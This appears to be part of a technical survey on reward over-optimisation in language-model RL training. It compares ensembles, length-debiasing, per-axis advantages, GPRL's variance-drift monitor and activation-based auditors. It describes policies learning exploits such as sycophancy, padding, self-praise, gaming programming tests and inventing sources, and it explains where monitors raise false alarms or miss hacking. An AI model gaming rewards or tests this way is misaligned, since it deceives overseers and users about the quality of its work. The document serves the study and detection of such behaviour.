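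The original method used several rule-based rewards, while the 2025 version uses one learned reward model and the most cautious of several measured proxy points. Limiting rewards at a proxy point addresses over-optimisation more directly than balancing them, because it can stop all the rewards from rising too far. But designers need a good measure of true quality to find that point, and one found by raising a single reward may be wrong when several rise together.

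Constraints can also set minimum scores, as in the constrained rule described earlier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets these minimums on rewards learned from preference data. If the learned safety reward is flawed, a policy could reach its minimum by exploiting the flaw.

### Reward-model ensembles and shared errors

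An ensemble scores each response with several reward models for the same goal. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on identical data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table shows how these work, using half the variance as the penalty:

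| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploits one model | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Exploits all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two cautious rules reject a response that only one reward model overrates, while the mean accepts it. None of the rules rejects a response that all five models overrate.

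Coste and colleagues used a setup similar to Gao and colleagues', with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent over single models, or about 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

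Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found clearer limits in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on summarisation and on helpful dialogue. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often and overestimated the quality of each other's choices.

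Ensembles with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But policies still learned exploits that every member rewarded. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

Differences in the training data may explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. In their experiment, the gold model defined the true reward and also labelled the data, so the labels contained random mistakes but no systematic bias. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human annotations. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

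More recent methods try to make ensembles cheaper or reward models more cautious:

- *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several expert subnetworks into a single reward model. It also cites earlier evidence that ensembles with separate small adapters resist hacking better than those that differ only in a final linear layer.
- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give lower scores to responses selected for their high scores, while still predicting the labelled preferences. This targets overestimates outside the data, but a bias in the labels can survive.
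- *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the probability that the reward model prefers the response to a reference response. The new reward cannot exceed 1, so extreme scores bring little extra benefit.

Bounding the reward may do less to prevent over-optimisation under GRPO. Suppose half the responses in a group beat the reference by 2 points and the other half, which exploit the reward model, beat it by 6. The bounded rewards are 0.88 and 0.998, but after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as with the raw scores.

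### ODIN's separate length score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tackled one shared bias directly, the tendency of reward models to prefer long responses. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The sum of the two learns to predict human preferences, while an additional loss separates them:

$$|\rho(r^Q,L)|-\rho(r^L,L)$$

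Here $L$ is the response length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. Minimising this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

ODIN almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At a given response length, policies trained with ODIN generally won more comparisons than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. This held for two training algorithms, even when the setup with the ordinary reward model was tuned more, including with length penalties and limits on the reward. Model-based judges made most of the comparisons, so it was sensible to plot their scores against length.

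Unlike a multi-dimensional advantage, ODIN separates an axis to remove it. This works for a bias that designers can identify and measure. It's harder to apply to persuasive but false arguments, which have no simple measure. Zero correlation also rules out only a linear relationship, so the quality score could still favour a particular range of lengths.

Removing a known bias may not prevent over-optimisation either. In the 2024 study of direct alignment, correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

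### The benchmark results of General Preference Reinforcement Learning

GPRL tests separate advantages with a learned reward model. Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs and compared a scalar reward model with the three-plane General Preference Model, both trained on the same preference data.

The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The starting model's published win rate is about 22.6 per cent. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models:

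| Training method | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Scalar | 40.37% | 38.56% | 1,969 |
| GPO | General Preference Model | 38.98% | 41.54% | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Scalar | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | General Preference Model | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

(Umer and colleagues give these lengths in tokens, but they limited training responses to 512 tokens, so the unit is probably characters.)

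General Preference Optimization (GPO), an older method, combines the planes into one score and trains on a fixed batch of responses in each round. With GPO, the General Preference Model led to much longer answers than the scalar model and a slightly lower length-controlled win rate. A reward model with several dimensions therefore doesn't prevent padding by itself. GPRL's answers were less than half as long, though its 512-token limit may have contributed.

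GPRL also led on the other benchmarks. It scored 8.33 on MT-Bench, against 7.69 for GRPO, and 37.98 on WildBench, against 35.41. The Arena-Hard result adds little because both won so few comparisons, 1.3 per cent for GPRL and 0.8 per cent for GRPO.

GPRL's 14.59-point lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval reflects changes to both the reward model and the advantage, as well as a controller that GRPO did not have. The controller shifts weight away from an axis whose share of the variation has grown, and strengthens the KL penalty. Umer and colleagues also compare the two methods at the third epoch, which favours GPRL because, by their account, GRPO had already peaked. They give GRPO's score as 43.18 in one place and 41.92 in another.

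### Separating the reward model from the advantage

Umer and colleagues also removed or changed one part of GPRL at a time:

| Version of GPRL | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.51% | 1,600 |
| One normalisation for all axes | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| No controller | 52.84% | 1,742 |
| One plane instead of three | 44.21% | 1,738 |

The second row best isolates the advantage because it keeps the same reward model and controller but normalises the three axes with a shared mean and standard deviation instead of separately. The axis weights were all 1 in the experiments, so apart from the controller's adjustments, shared normalisation ranks responses by the sum of their raw scores. Separate normalisation scored 4.17 points higher. The result was similar with the smaller reward model, where separate normalisation gave a win rate of 51.08 per cent and an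 average length of 1,699, compared with 47.13 per cent and 2,168 under shared normalisation.

Separate normalisation therefore accounts for less than a third of the lead over GRPO, at least when the controller is running. The other 10.42 points come from the richer reward model, the controller or both. Separating their effects would require training GRPO on the sum of the three scores with no controller, and that experiment is missing.

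The drop in length is some of the best evidence here for separate normalisation. It fits Umer and colleagues' explanation that, with shared normalisation, an axis correlated with length dominated the total. But the comparisons seem to come from single runs, and a language model judged the answers.

The experiment with one plane is harder to interpret because it changes the reward model as well as the advantage. It also disables the controller, since a single axis always accounts for all the variation. Performance peaked at three planes and fell slightly to 55.74 per cent with six. Umer and colleagues attribute the fall to the normalisation amplifying noise in the extra planes.

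The win rate rose with group size, from 47.83 per cent with two responses per prompt to 53.62 with four and 56.51 with eight, but only to 56.74 with sixteen. GPRL also improved three other starting models, to 58.27 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 74.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 63.79 for Qwen3-8B. These tests included no GRPO runs for comparison, so they show that the full method works on other models but not which part of it is responsible for the improvement.

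### Longer training

Umer and colleagues also extended training to five epochs, with and without the controller. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent:

| Reward model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
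| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Every run normalised each axis separately. Without the controller, performance still peaked at the second epoch and then fell by 8 to 9 points, the rise and fall typical of over-optimisation. **Separate advantages did not prevent the decline by themselves.**

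With the controller, performance held steady. It's not clear why, because the controller changes both the weights and the KL penalty, which it can raise from 0.01 to as much as 0.20. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works like early stopping, so part of the stability may come from the policy changing more slowly. An experiment with the stronger penalty but fixed weights would help separate the two effects.

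The reported drift values also leave it unclear why the controller helped. It acts only when measured drift exceeds 0.2, but the larger model's uncontrolled run ended the third epoch at 0.11. Even with the threshold raised to 0.4, the controlled run scored 55.62 per cent, compared with 52.84 without the controller. Drift may have risen above the threshold earlier and then fallen, or part of the gain may be chance. A threshold of 0.05 gave only 52.44 per cent, so acting too early seems to remove the benefit.

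### Which errors separate advantages can reduce

Computing advantages separately for each axis helps most when an error affects one axis and gives that axis's raw scores a large spread, as a verbosity bias might. GPRL's shorter answers suggest this can matter in practice.

Having several axes also helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each score is the same true quality plus an error with the same variance as that quality. One score then correlates with quality at 0.71, and the average of three correlates at 0.87. A plain sum gives the same benefit when the scores have equal spreads, so the benefit comes from the extra measurements rather than from separate normalisation. If all three scores share the same error, the average's correlation stays at 0.71 however the trainer normalises them.

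GPRL's axes may well share errors, because they come from one network trained on one set of preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining alone makes reward models' errors more alike. Using a separately pretrained reward model for each axis might reduce this problem, but it would not reduce a bias that all the annotators share.

Nor do separate advantages stop an exploit that raises one score at no cost to the others, as flattery might raise a helpfulness score.

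## How can the trade be noticed during training?

If the update fails to prevent a trade, the trade may still show up in the training log. Signals in the log differ in how early they warn of it and in what they miss.

### Curves, correlations and extremes

The simplest check is to plot the average score on each axis. This catches even a general decline, which subtracting the mean removes from the update. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and length separately for maths models. After training with GDPO, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 99.99 per cent of its answers within the length limit, up from 94.3 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 33.3 to 14.7 per cent. The sum of the two figures fell by only a tenth. A smaller model failed in the same way. Neither model failed when Jiang and colleagues left out GDPO's batch step, but that step should only rescale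 the advantages, so the cause is unclear.

Score curves show damage only after it has happened. The correlation between each axis's score and the advantage can reveal the trade earlier, because it indicates how the next update will push that axis. Ichihara and colleagues derived a formula for this correlation, but a trainer can compute it directly from the scores and advantages. An estimate from a single group is too noisy to use. If the true correlation is 0.2, an estimate from one group of sixteen responses is typically off by about 0.25, while an average over 64 prompts is off by about 0.03.

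A correlation that stays negative is a clear warning, but a positive one is only weak evidence that no trade is happening. In Lu and Jiang's experiment, accuracy fell even though its covariance with the combined score was negative on almost no training prompts. In the model of guesses and attempts, correctness can correlate positively with the advantage across individual responses even while guesses replace attempts.

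Averages can also hide a problem that starts in a few responses. Suppose all responses are about 2,000 tokens long, and then 1 per cent of them grow to 16,000. The average rises by only 7 per cent, but the maximum rises eightfold. In GDPO's maths test, the longest responses under GRPO grew sharply at about the time correctness began to fall again. The maximum depends on a single response, so the share of responses above some limit is a steadier measure.

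Such checks work only for features someone has thought to track. Wang and colleagues, whose survey proposed the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, compare chasing one artefact after another to "whack-a-mole". They are also sceptical of the common practice of tracking the KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, and a flattering tone can raise the reward a lot while adding very little divergence.

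### Metrics that training never optimises

A held-out metric is a score that plays no part in the reward. If the training reward rises while the held-out metric falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provoked hacking on purpose and found that how well this check works depends on the metric.

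They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a judge model, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as praise for the response itself. The training reward was therefore a sum of two axes, one of them deliberately worthless. In six of eight runs, the total kept rising while the ordinary judge's score fell or levelled off. Plotting the two parts separately made the hacking visible. Afterwards, the researchers tested the models on benchmarks that had played no part in training. These are the results for models trained to follow instructions:

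| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

IFBench, which tests instruction following, exposed all three hacks. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored two points higher than the one trained without a bonus. The gap may be due to chance, but a team that relied on Arena-Hard would have had no warning. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored the hacked style. A held-out judge is therefore most useful if it works differently from the training judge, for example by running code or checking facts.

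Held-out metrics are also noisy. When a model gets half of 500 questions right, chance typically moves its score by about 2.2 points, so a small decline takes several evaluations to confirm. A team that uses the held-out metric to pick the best of many checkpoints has also started to optimise that metric.

In the same experiments, the researchers tested whether hacking can be detected without a clean score. They gave detectors only the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from the six hacked runs, and asked when the hacking began. Their own detector, a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, dated the onset in all six runs with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that judged each step's reasoning in isolation missed the hacking in three runs. A style can look harmless in any one response and stand out only when compared with earlier ones. Because every run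 contained hacking, the comparison did not measure how often the detectors raise false alarms.

### GPRL's drift monitor

GPRL cannot use ordinary reward curves because its preference model only compares responses in pairs. Wins and losses cancel, so the average score within a group is always zero on every axis, however good the responses are. Umer and colleagues instead monitor how much the scores vary.

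At step $t$, the monitor computes each axis's share of the total variance, and then the KL divergence of these shares from the shares at the start of training:

$$\alpha_l(t)=\frac{\text{Var}(\hat s_l)}{\sum_{m}\text{Var}(\hat s_m)},\qquad D(t)=\sum_l\alpha_l(t)\ln\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}$$

Here $\hat s_l$ is a response's average score on axis $l$ relative to the rest of its group, before normalisation. The *drift* $D$ is zero when the shares match their starting values. The idea is that when a policy starts to exploit one axis, the differences between responses concentrate on that axis.

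Suppose three axes start with equal shares and then shift to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first axis contributes $0.8\ln 2.4=0.70$ to the drift, and the other two together contribute $0.2\ln 0.3=-0.24$. The total is 0.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), well above the default threshold of 0.2. A run that starts with equal shares crosses that threshold when one axis reaches about 64 per cent, if the other two stay equal.

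Above the threshold, a controller changes the weight of each axis through a multiplier $m_l$, which starts at 1:

$$m_l\leftarrow m_l\left(\frac{\alpha_l(0)}{\alpha_l(t)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

It then rescales the multipliers to average 1. At full correction strength ($\gamma=1$), the multipliers in the example are 0.42, 3.33 and 3.33 before rescaling, and 0.18, 1.41 and 1.41 after. The default strength of 0.5 makes the correction milder, with rescaled multipliers of 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27.

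However, the corrections accumulate because the monitor measures unweighted scores, so changing the multipliers does not reduce the drift until the policy changes. If the shares stayed at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first axis would have less than 1 per cent of its original weight after five corrections at the default strength.

With each correction, the controller also multiplies the weight of the KL penalty by 1.5, from 0.01 to a maximum of 0.20, which it reaches after eight corrections. Once drift falls below the threshold, the weight shrinks by 1 per cent per step and takes about 300 steps to return to 0.01. A false alarm lasting eight steps could therefore slow learning for much longer.

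### Does a growing share of variance mean hacking?

Variance can also grow because the model is learning as intended. For a yes-or-no reward with success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It is highest at 50 per cent, which is also where GRPO's learning signal is strongest according to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026). If correctness improves from 5 to 50 per cent while two other axes stay the same, its variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.25. If the three axes started with equal shares of the total variance, correctness would then account for 72 per cent of it.

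An exploit that has fully succeeded has the opposite effect. Once every response uses it, the responses hardly differ on that axis. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes this loss of variation in policies that have settled on one kind of response. The table applies the monitor to each case, with the default correction strength:

| What happened on the first axis | Shares of variance | Drift | New multipliers |
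|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit is spreading | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.45, 1.27, 1.27 |
| Honest success rose from 5% to 50% | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54, 1.23, 1.23 |
| Every response uses the exploit | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.14, 0.43, 0.43 |

The monitor raises an alarm in all three cases, but only the first correction makes sense. In the second case, the controller nearly halves the weight on an axis where the model is improving. In the third, it more than doubles the weight on the exploited axis. The numbers are invented, and GPRL's scores are continuous rather than yes-or-no, but the same objections apply to any measure based on variance alone.

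Jiang and colleagues interpret variance in the opposite way. Their method, DVAO, treats a reward that varies more within a group as a stronger learning signal and gives it more weight. In the second case, it would set the relative weights to 1.60, 0.70 and 0.70. Neither interpretation is right in general, because variance doesn't show whether the higher-scoring responses are actually better.

When a reward has an average score, that average helps to separate these cases. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how close each reward's batch average is to its maximum, and reduces the weight of rewards that are close to it. If the exploited reward averaged 0.98 out of 1, the method's basic setting would multiply that reward's weight by 0.02, whereas GPRL's controller would raise the weight. The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 maths comparisons.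 However, it cannot distinguish mastery from exploitation, and a faulty reward that the model has not yet learned to earn keeps almost all its weight. For GPRL, a trainer could recover an average by scoring new responses against a fixed set of responses from the starting model.

Because drift is measured from the start of training, an imbalance at the first step also counts as normal. In the example by Hu and colleagues where one reward supplies 91 per cent of the total's variance, the drift would be zero as long as the shares did not change. GPRL's separate normalisation deals with that kind of imbalance, but a trainer who used the monitor with a plain sum of the rewards would not have this protection.

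### False alarms and missed cases

Umer and colleagues do not label any training steps as healthy or hacked, so their results give no rate of false alarms or misses. The runs without the controller offer some indirect evidence. For the preference model with eight billion parameters, this table sets drift beside the win rates given earlier:

| End of epoch | Drift | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
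| 1 | 0.02 | 49.74% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 55.92% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 52.84% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 47.82% |

Drift rises as performance falls, which supports the monitor. But by the end of the third epoch, both win rates had begun to fall while drift was still below the threshold, here and with the two-billion-parameter preference model (0.18). Unless drift spiked between these readings, the monitor would have missed the start of both declines.

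Umer and colleagues attribute the poor result at a threshold of 0.05 to early correction, which removes useful signal because honest training also concentrates variance on whichever axis the prompts reward. In effect, they concede that the monitor raises false alarms at low thresholds.

There may be some at the default threshold too. At the end of the second epoch, the run with the controller was two points behind the run without it. If drift stayed near 0.04, the controller should have done nothing and the two runs should have scored about the same. Either the controller reacted to a temporary spike in drift or the gap is due to chance. If chance can produce a two-point gap, the controller's 3.67-point gain at the third epoch is also less certain.

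Small groups make the readings less reliable. With two responses per prompt instead of eight, final drift was about three times as high for both preference models, even with the controller on. Part of the increase is probably an artefact. A divergence cannot be negative, so random errors in the shares tend to push it up.

### Looking inside the reward model

The signals described so far use scores or the text of responses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before it produces a score. In the first stage, one model learns to find responses that earn undeserved reward, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise them from those activations. In the second stage, the trainer reduces the reward for any response that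 the Auditor classifies as exploitative.

The method requires the reward model's activations to contain information that its score discards. To test this, Beigi and colleagues took 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses that all had high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, so the score barely separated them. The Auditor gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and the exploitative ones 0.21. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

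The main experiments covered three kinds of exploit: agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy), padding, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before training | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
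| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Held-out programming tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the exploitation with almost no loss of usefulness, and the pattern was similar for two other models. Test gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training.

The detection figures need more caution because the genuine responses came from the same dataset as the Auditor's positive training examples, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognise that dataset's style. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified only 4 to 9 per cent of responses in either direction. Elsewhere they report a 0.79 to 0.84 probability that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploitative one. Such low error rates would require a higher probability, so the two results cannot describe the same responses. The ranking result presumably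 comes from a harder test set.

It also transfers poorly to unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or padding detected the other with a ranking figure of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from test gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The method needs access to the internals of a reward model that stays fixed during training, so it does not apply to rewards computed by simple rules. It was built for a single score and does not identify which quality the policy has sacrificed. Once the Auditor helps to set the reward, it is no longer an independent check, because it is part of what training optimises.

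### When nothing measures the axis

Suppose two training runs match in response length, drift and score on every axis, but one model has started inventing sources. If no reward or held-out metric checks sources, any statistic computed from these measurements will be the same for both runs, so no threshold can tell them apart. Inspecting the reward model's activations helps only if they reflect whether a source is real. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures caused by gaps in the preference data may need other remedies.

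Detecting such a failure requires new information, either from another metric or from people who read the responses. Reading can reveal a problem that nobody has named in advance. If 1 per cent of responses show some new behaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the reader still has to recognise the behaviour, and an invented source can look exactly like a real one until someone tries to find it.
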